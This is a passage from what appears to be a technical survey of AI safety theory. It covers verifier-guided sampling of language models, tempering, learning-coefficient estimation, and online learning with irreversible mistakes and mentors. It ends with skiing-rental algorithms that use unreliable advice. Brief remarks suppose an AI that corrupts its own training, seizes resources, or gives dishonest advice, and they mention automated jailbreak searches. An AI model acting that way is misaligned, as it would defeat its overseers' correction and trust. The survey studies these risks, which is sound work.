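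The proof shows that the walk has no severe bottlenecks by bounding its *conductance* from below. Conductance is the smallest probability, over all regions that hold at most half of the stationary distribution, of leaving the region in one step. In the tree, a connected region that excludes the root has a single topmost node, and the walk can always leave through the link above it. With perfect scores, the weights of the links at each depth below that node add up to at most the weight of this exit link. There are at most H depths, so the region cannot be much more than H times as heavy as its exit link. Imperfect scores loosen this bound by a factor of k², so the conductance is at least 1/(4k²H). The mixing time grows at most as the inverse square of the conductance, up to a logarithmic factor. For a text of 100 tokens and scores within 5%, the constants in the proof give about 390,000 steps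 before the logarithmic factor, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of steps grows than for choosing a run length.

Even with perfect scores, the walk is as likely to remove a token as to add one, so it moves slowly towards the leaves, whereas forward sampling would need only H steps. The walk's extra steps protect against bad scores, so a developer with a nearly perfect verifier would not need them.

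A trained verifier will rarely be accurate on every partial text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker theorem that requires accuracy only on average over the beginnings of texts drawn from π*, and doesn't require an exact final check. The number of steps now grows as H⁵. For all but a fraction δ of the target distribution, the walk produces each text at least δ/(48Hk²) times as often as it should, where k now bounds the average error ratios. With H = 100, k = 1.05 and δ = 0.1, a text may still appear about 53,000 times too rarely, which is no better than the worst case above. But this factor grows more slowly with text length. At 200 tokens it is about 106,000, while the worst-case distortion of forward sampling with 5% errors is about 490 million.

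The distribution over which the error is averaged matters. In the previous section, Huang and colleagues based their guarantees on a reward model's average squared error on the base policy's outputs. For long texts, a small average squared error in the logarithm of the score is not enough, even if it holds under both π₀ and π*. In a counterexample from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base policy almost never starts with the token 0, but half of the target texts do. After that token, the target nearly always continues with one particular string, and the verifier gives no information about which one. Without a check at the end, any method can make a quarter of the target distribution more than 2^(H−3) times too rare. A developer who trains the verifier on the base policy's texts could easily miss such a branch.

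### Results with trained verifiers

The most detailed test used strings of 32 brackets that must open and close correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then used it to complete a string that began with only round brackets. They drew 3,000 completions with each method, without a final check.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
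|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Walk | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| Walk with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Choosing the best of eight candidates at every token gave the most correct answers, but they were nearly always the same ones. The walk's answers were as varied as those from forward sampling and had far fewer mistakes, but the walk took 23 times as many steps. Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. A theorem for the original Sinclair–Jerrum walk shows that this helps when the scores are nearly accurate.

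For 12 openings, Rohatgi and colleagues also compared where the opening brackets fell with where they should have fallen, this time with a true check at the end. The walk had a smaller error than forward sampling on all 12, but the improvement ranged from large (0.54 to 0.18) to slight (0.32 to 0.30). With momentum, the walk's average error was about the same as forward sampling's. Rejection sampling, which is exact, took fewer steps than the walk on two of the openings and at most 2.3 times as many on the rest, so there is little reason to prefer the walk for texts this short. The walk's advantage over rejection sampling should grow with length, but these tests are too small to show by how much.

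The sentence without an "e" shows the same problem in ordinary English. The usual method blocks any token that contains the letter, which amounts to forward sampling with a crude verifier. In one sentence it produced, a woman buys "two hamburgars", presumably because the model had started a word it could not finish correctly without an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged the walk's sentences more coherent more than half the time, although this test used no trained verifier.

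Stepping back did not always help. When the task was to write test cases for Python functions, the walk was more accurate than forward sampling if the verifier used the model's internal states for all the tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when the verifier used only the state at the last token.

### Many partial texts at once

The walk is slow partly because it takes one step at a time. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse *particle filtering*, which develops N partial texts in parallel. At each step, it adds a token to every text and weights the text by its new score divided by its old one. It then draws N texts from this weighted pool, so promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear. If no token is more than C times as likely under π* as under π₀, the output differs from π* in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any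 event) by at most

H × √(C(1 + χ²)/N),

where χ² is the largest χ² divergence, over all lengths, between the partial texts of π* and those implied by the scores. This requires the scores to be accurate only on average, and with enough processors the time grows as H instead of H².

The number of texts can be very large, however. With H = 100, C = 1.5 and perfect scores, the bound requires 1.5 million partial texts to guarantee an error of 0.1, whereas forward sampling would need only one text. Part of this gap comes from looseness in the bound, but Golowich and colleagues prove that plain particle filtering needs at least on the order of √H texts even with perfect scores. Adding a rejection step removes this requirement. With imperfect scores, any filter that chooses which texts to keep without using later scores needs a number of texts that grows at least about as fast as log H / log log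 H. The walk avoids this limit because it can use a later score to undo an earlier choice.

In controlled tests with a small Qwen model, the sampling error rose with C and with the verifier's error, much as the theory predicts. On 500 competition math problems, filtering with 32 partial texts matched or beat best-of-32 on the vast majority. But when the researchers varied the verifier on ten of these problems, a larger χ² often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. Someone who needs only one right answer can accept that loss, so a guarantee about matching π* may be wrong for mathematics, though it suits tasks in which variety matters.

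A verifier may also measure the wrong thing. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to learn a verifier that judges, yes or no, whether the latest step follows validly from the earlier ones, where validity can mean correctness, safety or agreement with people's preferences. Whether a step is valid is different from how likely it is to lead to success. In an example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a beam search that ranked partial proofs by the correctness of each step kept expanding a recurrence and never reached the key argument. In another example, most of the base policy's samples gave the right answer, but the verifier gave higher scores to reasoning that confused a dictionary's guide words with words of related meaning, and guided sampling did worse than a simple majority vote. The theorems about the walk do not rule this out, because a verifier with such large errors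 has a very large k.

### Separated modes and tempering

The tree walk mixes quickly because every branch connects to the root, but other random walks on texts may lack such a hub. Suppose a walk rewrites one token of a finished text at a time, and the target distribution has two *modes*, or clusters of likely texts. For example, answers in one cluster might recommend a treatment while answers in the other advise against it. If every text between the clusters is a million times less likely than those inside them, the walk takes on the order of a million steps to cross. A developer who ran it for a thousand steps would see only one kind of answer and might conclude that the model never gives the other.

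*Tempering* is the standard remedy. It runs further copies of the walk on flattened distributions,

π_T(y) ∝ π*(y)^(1/T),

and lets copies at neighbouring temperatures T swap positions. At T = 3, a barrier of one in a million becomes one in a hundred, so the hot copies cross it easily and pass their positions down. A strict rule gains nothing from this, because a text with probability zero keeps it at every temperature. One would have to replace the rule with a large penalty.

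A chatbot's temperature setting flattens each choice of token separately, so it can't substitute for flattening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model writes aa half the time and ba and bb a quarter of the time each. Flattening whole texts completely gives each a probability of 1/3. Flattening the token choices changes nothing, because the model already picks a or b with equal probability as the first token, and does the same for the second token after b. Flattening whole texts requires knowing how many continuations follow each choice, which is the problem a process verifier was meant to solve.

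Tempering can also miss narrow modes. Suppose one text has probability 1/2, and about a million others (2²⁰) share the other half equally. At T = 2, the single text keeps only about 0.1% of the probability, so the hot copies rarely find it. Ge, Lee and Risteski proved in 2018 that a form of tempering works in polynomial time on mixtures of smooth bumps that all have the same shape. The likely texts of a language model have no such regularity, so the proof does not cover them.

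### Sampling weights instead of texts

Researchers also use random walks to study the weights of a trained network. Let L(w) be its loss at weights w, and let w* be the weights that training reached. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, describes how the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε does:

volume of {w near w* : L(w) ≤ L(w*) + ε} ≈ c × ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors.

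For a single weight with L = w², the volume is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For the flatter L = w⁴, λ = 1/4. A lower λ means that more nearby weights perform equally well, and in this sense the network has found a simpler solution.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate based on sampling weights near w* with probability proportional to

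exp(−nb L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where n is the number of training examples, b = 1/ln n, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nb × (average L(w) − L(w*)).

It gives the right answer in both one-weight examples when γ is negligible. The samples come from *Langevin* sampling, which alternates small steps downhill with small random kicks:

w ← w − (η/2)[nb ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η × (standard normal noise).

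Separated modes help here, because λ describes one solution and a walk that crossed to another would make the estimate wrong. But the walk must still explore the neighbourhood of its own solution. If it stops before it has climbed far enough from w*, the estimate is too low. If it finds a place with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can even be negative.

The theory behind the formula assumes ideal samples and a large n. In practice, researchers estimate the gradient from small batches of data and run the walk for a limited time. The usual convergence proofs for Langevin sampling require the loss to rise steadily away from its minimum, or a similar condition, and the flat directions that make λ interesting tend to violate this. Researchers can check the estimate on deep linear networks, where the exact λ is known, but a match there is only evidence, not proof, that the estimate is accurate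 for language models.

UK AISI lists as an open question whether λ, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. Any such prediction would need more information than λ. If every preference in a reward model's training data were reversed, flipping the sign of the model's final layer would give a model with the same λ that fits the new data exactly as well as the original model fit the old data.

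## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

A system that learns while acting in the world may not get a second attempt after a mistake, unlike a sampler, which can reject a bad text and draw another. Most of the theory about such systems, known as *online learning*, assumes they can recover from any mistake.

### Mistake bounds

In the standard model, a learner receives inputs one at a time, chooses an action for each, and then sees which action was correct. Suppose the correct actions always follow one rule from a known list of N rules. The learner can choose each action by majority vote among the rules that have been right so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the learner drops them. It therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes (19 for a million rules), however long it runs and whoever chooses the inputs.

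A guarantee of this kind is a *mistake bound*. Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that the best possible bound equals a number now called the *Littlestone dimension* of the list. It is the largest d for which an adversary can ask d questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers fits some rule on the list. This number can be infinite even for simple rules, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with c unknown. An adversary can keep asking about a distance between the longest known to require braking and the shortest known not to, and declare the learner wrong every time.

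If no rule on the list is always right, the learner aims for low regret compared with the best rule. Typical algorithms keep total regret to roughly √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

### When no single decision matters much

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* uses this kind of guarantee to isolate one part of the alignment problem. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Write Vₜ(y) for the expected V if the system outputs y at step t and makes only aligned decisions afterwards. Let ρ be the largest difference in Vₜ between two outputs, and let k be the number of steps before the system can learn from what it did. The goal is to lose no more than a constant times

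ρk√T

compared with an aligned system. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a constant of 1, the permitted loss is 0.1 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.01 per step over a million.

Suppose that designers could compute Vₜ exactly and kept training the system on it. To find the total loss, we can start with a run in which every decision is aligned and replace the decisions with the system's actual ones, one at a time and in order. Each replacement lowers V by Vₜ(aligned output) − Vₜ(actual output), because Vₜ assumes that all later decisions are aligned. The total loss is the sum of these differences, which is what a regret bound limits. If the type of input changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

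Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, has a √T regret bound when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold relative to the best model that training can find, and says he would revise this view if experiments contradicted it. The larger gap is that nobody can compute Vₜ. He accepts this because he wanted to separate the search for a good objective from the problem of rare disasters.

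A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards break every large change into tiny steps spread over thousands of days, but conditions could still deteriorate through a thousand steps that people do not understand. The low-stakes assumption rules out any AI that can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources.

### Predicting a chatbot's mistakes

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply mistake bounds to language models. They treat each safe response to a forbidden request as a rule on a list, and they count a mistake when the model's choice of token departs from the safest response. The Littlestone dimension of the list would show how many mistakes to expect. But Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, if a common conjecture about the hardness of logic problems is true,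 no polynomial-time method can estimate this dimension to within a constant factor, even given the whole list as a table. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that users cannot predict a model's alignment and that attackers cannot predictably break it, which they call *safety symmetry*.

The conclusion about attackers does not follow, because an attacker needs only one harmful reply and the proof does not show that finding one requires knowing the dimension. Spelda and Stritecky themselves describe automated searches for jailbreaks that work without it. Their conclusion about users is also weaker than it sounds, because the dimension describes the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence. Even someone who could compute it would learn little about a particular chatbot.

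Their illustration is very small. They asked GPT-4o what we can learn from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension, and counted one sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the ideal safe answer. When they attached the paper, the model opened with that sentence. When they added a false hint instead, it answered incorrectly. This shows that context can steer a model, but it does not test the mistake bound.

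### Why low average regret is not enough

A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is right 99% of the time, which is excellent by the standards of online learning. If each mistake carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the learner survives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To survive with 95% probability, it would have to either make only one such mistake or cut the risk of each of the 100 to about 0.05%.

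*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that trial and error cannot achieve this, using an example with two environments. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Like the cleaning robot with its two chutes, the learner must choose blindly, but here a single wrong choice is permanent. The learner therefore expects to lose at least half of all possible reward in at least one of the environments.

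Requiring a learner to do well in every environment makes the problem worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

Most theorists avoid the difficulty by assuming that the environment has no traps or that someone periodically resets the learner. Others compare the learner only with the best result still achievable from its current position, so a learner already in a trap counts as performing perfectly.

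### A model of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, write the danger into the objective and give the agent a *mentor*, a trusted adviser whom it can ask for the right action. In round t, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action m(x) and takes it. The payoff μₜ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is therefore the product

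μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The total regret can shrink because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful in longer runs.

The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor, so it needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues represent inputs as points in n-dimensional space and assume *local generalisation*: for some number L,

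|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the mentor's action was right for a similar situation x′, using it in x adds little risk.

### Ask constantly or almost surely fail

These assumptions are not enough by themselves. If the share of inputs on which an algorithm asks the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the inputs are uniformly random between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

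The proof divides the inputs into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the payoff of the other falls from 1 at the edges to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. The safe action can therefore differ between sections without violating local generalisation, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose L = 1, a million rounds are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and in those the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.0025% each, so its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

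The construction needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, every dip would be so shallow that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### Asking only when a situation is unfamiliar

In this construction, the mentor's choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. The positive result assumes a pattern, in that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is learnable in ordinary online learning. The class is learnable if its Littlestone dimension d is finite, or if its *VC dimension* d is finite and no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. For the braking rule it is 1, and the condition on inputs stops an adversary from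 choosing inputs closer and closer to the threshold forever.

With two actions and a small number ε, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, with probability 1/√(εT), ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
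4. Search a memory of earlier answers for the nearest input at which the mentor chose that same action.
5. If it is further away than ε^(1/n), ask the mentor, follow the answer and add it to the memory.
6. If it is closer, take the proposed action.

Steps 2 and 3 adapt Hedge, a standard online algorithm, and limit the number of mistakes to about εT. The memory limits the added risk of each mistake to Lε^(1/n), because the mentor took the same action at a nearby input. Multiplying the two gives a total regret of about

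L × T × ε^(1 + 1/n),

apart from factors that depend on d, σ and the logarithm of T.

This example ignores those factors and sets n = 1, L = 1, T = one million and ε = 10⁻⁴, the value the theorem recommends. The agent again makes about 100 mistakes, but each now carries a risk of 0.01% instead of 5%, so it has about a 99% chance of surviving them all. It asks about 100,000 questions at random and another 10,000 or so about unfamiliar inputs.

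In general, up to logarithmic factors, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The agent never sees payoffs, so a single run meets the guarantee for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and the condition on inputs. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary can choose each input exactly.

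### From survival to reward

The 2024 model measures only survival, so the agent gets no credit for doing anything useful. It also leaves open whether an agent could earn high reward when its actions have lasting effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that it can, under similar assumptions, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025; final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

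The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. The number of states can be infinite, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the mentor's total reward over its own run minus the agent's total reward over its own. If the agent falls into a trap in the first round, its regret therefore grows in every later round.

The proof starts with a learner that sees the correct action after every round, and it extends the guarantee in three steps, known as reductions:

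1. The learner trains only on a random sample of about k of the T rounds. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the expected number of mistakes rises from at most d to at most dT/k.
2. The agent follows this learner in familiar states and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. If "familiar" means within a distance ε of a suitable earlier answer, the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
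3. The algorithm stays the same. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the added risk from the second step.

If n, d and L are all 1 and T is one million, the theorem's recommended values are about 31,600 for k and 0.001 for ε. The agent then makes about 32 mistakes, with a combined risk of 0.032. The third step converts this risk into a loss of at most about 32,000 units of reward, out of a possible million.

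The third step works because the guarantee on added risk holds for every suitable payoff function, including those that describe how an action changes the probabilities of the next state. An action borrowed from a nearby state shifts those probabilities by at most Lε. Over the whole run, the shifts add up to 0.032, so the agent's chance of being in any set of states never differs from the mentor's by more than that. The agent therefore loses at most about 0.032 units of reward per round by being in worse states. This argument works only if the algorithm avoids catastrophe in every suitable environment, because an agent can avoid catastrophe in a single environment and still earn nothing.

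The new algorithm's total added risk and the fraction of rounds in which it asks a question both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. The table compares the two papers at one million rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Added risk, 2024 | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 | Either quantity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
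| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 formula would take 10²² rounds to fall to 10%. This is because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, and the number it needs grows exponentially with n. Irreversibility is not the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in 2012, in a setting where the agent can recover from every error. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

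### Delegation and pessimism

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for *delegative reinforcement learning*, a model in which an agent in a world with traps can let an advisor choose the action. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. Her *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) introduced this weaker requirement, replacing an earlier one that the advisor's most likely action be optimal.

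The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. If so, the agent delegates to the advisor.

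If the agent cares about roughly the next H rounds, the share of reward it loses shrinks like H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows only like H^(1/4). The agent can also do much better than its advisor. In a world without traps, for example, an advisor who acts at random meets the requirement, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

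However, the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on lost reward does not drop below 100% until H reaches about 10¹⁴, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is only 1. The theorem also does not apply if the advisor takes a fatal action even once in a billion times. The agent would treat that action as safe because the advisor sometimes takes it, and could then take it every time.

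*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the mentor differently. Its agent assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of models of the world. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

For example, suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% to three models. A new shortcut is worth 1 in the first and third but 0 in the second, while the familiar route is worth 0.7 in all three. The shortcut has the higher average value, 0.94. At β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. At β = 0.95, it also considers the second and stays on the familiar route.

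An agent that plans for the worst case would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it learn from a mentor. The agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to its beliefs. If the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor. The chance of asking approaches zero, and the agent's value approaches at least the mentor's. Both values are measured from the agent's current position, so an earlier disaster would not count against the agent.

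A separate theorem about disasters shows that, for any event in a broad class, designers can choose β so that the probability of the agent being the first to cause the event is as close to 0 as they like. They don't need to know how to describe the event. The protection ends once the mentor has caused the event.

| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent must know | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | A countable list of models that includes the truth | A learnable class that includes the mentor's policy |
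| When it trusts an action | Every remaining hypothesis allows the advisor to take it | Its worst case among the likeliest models is acceptable | The mentor took it in a similar state |
| Reward | Nearly optimal | At least the mentor's, in the limit | Nearly the mentor's |
| Main obstacle | Few hypotheses and states | Far too much computation | Exponential growth with n |

Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is intractable and hope that approximations will keep some of its properties. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues avoid reasoning over models of the world but still need a finite list of policies. For the 2024 algorithm, the theorem allows this list to contain about 10⁵⁶ policies when the VC dimension is 10 and ε = 10⁻⁴. The agent would have to go through all of them repeatedly. Plaut and colleagues said in 2025 that their method is not ready for practical use.

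### Mentors, similarity and time

An agent that only matches its mentor inherits the mentor's risks. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in each round, it has a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no mentor is almost always safe.

The mentor must also follow one fixed policy, which excludes a doctor whose decisions change with fatigue or a panel that changes its mind. An adviser who may be wrong needs different algorithms. The theory also assumes that the agent defers to its overseer. Asking for demonstrations has one advantage over relying on a supervisor to intervene. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

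The measure of similarity is harder to supply. The agent needs the exact distance from the current situation to the nearest relevant one in memory, though it does not need to know L or build the space of inputs. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. The risk also grows with L. In the example with 100 mistakes, raising L from 1 to 100 raises the risk of each mistake to 1% and cuts the chance of survival from 99% to 37%.

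They give the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a space that records size as a single number violates the assumption, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. But building that space requires knowing that the risk jumps there, which the agent may not have learned yet.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether asking for help in unfamiliar situations can reduce *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a proxy goal that matches the true goal during training but not afterwards. Goal misgeneralisation is a hard case for any measure of similarity. Suppose the cleaning robot trained only in rooms where the bin stood by the door, and learned to take dirt to the door. A room with the bin in a corner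 may look familiar in every respect that the robot has learned to notice, so it would have no reason to ask for help.

The models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A surgical robot can perhaps pause for an answer, but a car about to hit something cannot. If answers take time, the agent needs a safe way to wait, and the theorems do not provide one. Answering the 110,000 questions in the example would also burden the mentor. At one minute each, they would take more than 1,800 hours, or about 46 weeks of full-time work at 40 hours a week.

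Some tasks have no mentor. In *Learning to be cautious*, Morrill, Sieusahai and colleagues look for an agent that discovers for itself when and how to be careful. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from harm that is serious but not fatal, as someone who has had bad food poisoning may take more care with food. Their current model cannot represent this, because the agent never observes how close it came to catastrophe. Learning from such harm also would not help in Kosoy's two-action example, where the first wrong choice is permanent and no milder harm comes before it.

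## Using advice that may be wrong

The algorithms in the previous section treat a mentor's answers as correct. A developer who consults a capable AI system cannot assume this, because the system may be mistaken or dishonest. Researchers who study online algorithms, which make decisions before receiving all their input, have found ways to benefit from unreliable advice while limiting the damage from bad advice.

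### Renting or buying skis

The usual measure of an online algorithm is its *competitive ratio*:

competitive ratio = the largest value, over all inputs, of (the algorithm's cost / OPT),

where OPT is the lowest possible cost in hindsight. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 never pays more than twice what it would have paid if it had known the future.

In the standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and does not know how many days the season will last. OPT is the number of days or 100, whichever is smaller. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season ends that day, she pays 199 instead of 100, a ratio of 1.99. Choosing the purchase day at random can lower the ratio to about 1.58 on average.

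Suppose someone forecasts the length of the season. The skier could buy at once if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise never buy. She pays OPT whenever the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 10,000, she pays 10,000 instead of 100, and a longer season would make the ratio worse.

Two numbers describe how well a rule uses advice. Its *consistency* is its competitive ratio when the advice is exactly right, and its *robustness* is its ratio when the advice can be anything at all. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first presented in 2018, give a rule that controls both. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust, and rounds up to whole days:

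- If the forecast is 100 days or more, she buys at the start of day 100λ.
- If the forecast is shorter, she buys at the start of day 100/λ, provided the season lasts that long.

With λ = 0.5, she buys on day 50 or day 200.

| Forecast | Actual season | She pays | OPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | 80 days | 80 | 80 | 1 |
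| Short | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

In general, the consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ, or 1.5 and 3 here. More trust improves the first number and worsens the second:

| λ | Buys after a long forecast | Buys after a short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 100 | Day 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | Day 20 | Day 500 | 1.2 | 6 |
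| 0.1 | Day 10 | Day 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

The rule works because the forecast can change the purchase date only within a fixed range. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states that, for a skier who can buy at any moment, a plan has robustness r if and only if the purchase falls between day 100/(r − 1) and day 100(r − 1). For r = 3, that is between day 50 and day 200.

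### Small errors

After a short forecast, waiting until day 200 to buy helps the skier when the forecast is slightly wrong. If the forecast is 95 days and the season lasts 110, she pays 110 by waiting but 199 by buying on day 100. If only consistency and robustness mattered, she would have no reason to wait, because buying on day 100 also costs nothing extra when the forecast is right and never costs more than 1.99 times OPT.

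Kumar and colleagues capture this with a second bound. If the forecast is wrong by η days,

ratio ≤ 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT).

At λ = 0.5, this bound is below 2, the ratio she could get by ignoring the forecast, only if the error is less than a quarter of OPT, or 25 days in a long season.

*Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that in other problems, algorithms with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness can be extremely brittle, meaning that a small error in the advice can make them perform much worse. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of one-way trading, where someone exchanges one currency for another at changing rates. A developer may therefore learn little from a good ratio under perfect advice about how an algorithm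 performs when the advice is slightly wrong.

### Can a better rule avoid the trade-off?

For skiers who do not randomise, the answer is no. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 days and the skier wants a consistency of 1.5. If the forecast is right, OPT is 100, so she can spend at most 150 and must buy by day 51. An adversary can then end the season on the day she buys. If that is day 51, she has paid 150 instead of 51, a ratio of 2.94, and buying earlier raises the ratio. As the price of skis grows, the ratio for buying on the last day she can approaches 3.

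The skier can do better by randomising. Wei and Zhang prove that no randomised rule with a robustness of 3 can have a consistency below 3 ln 1.5, or about 1.22. A rule from Kumar and colleagues comes close to this limit when skis are expensive. When the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on a random day among roughly the first 40, with later days slightly more likely. These ratios use her average cost and apply when whoever sets the length of the season cannot see her random choice.

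The same limit applies when the advice recommends actions instead of forecasting a number. In online vertex cover, a network appears piece by piece, and the algorithm must select points so that every link has at least one selected end. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves that a deterministic algorithm for this problem with a robustness of 1 + 1/λ cannot have a consistency below 1 + λ.

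In some problems, no rule does better than tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the advice. Suppose a seller has a forecast of every offer, but sees the actual offers one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. Let C be the fraction of the best offer that the seller can guarantee when the forecasts are right, and R the fraction when they are arbitrary. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) proves that C + R ≤ 1. A seller who tosses a fair coin to choose between following the forecasts and using a standard rule that guarantees half the best offer gets C = 3/4 and R = 1/4, which reaches this limit.

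Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the forecast would not protect the skier, because her losses have no upper limit. If she has even a 1% chance of exactly following a forecast of a short season, a season of a million days costs her at least 10,000 on average, or 100 times OPT. She needs a rule that limits the forecast's effect on her decision.

### An AI system as the adviser

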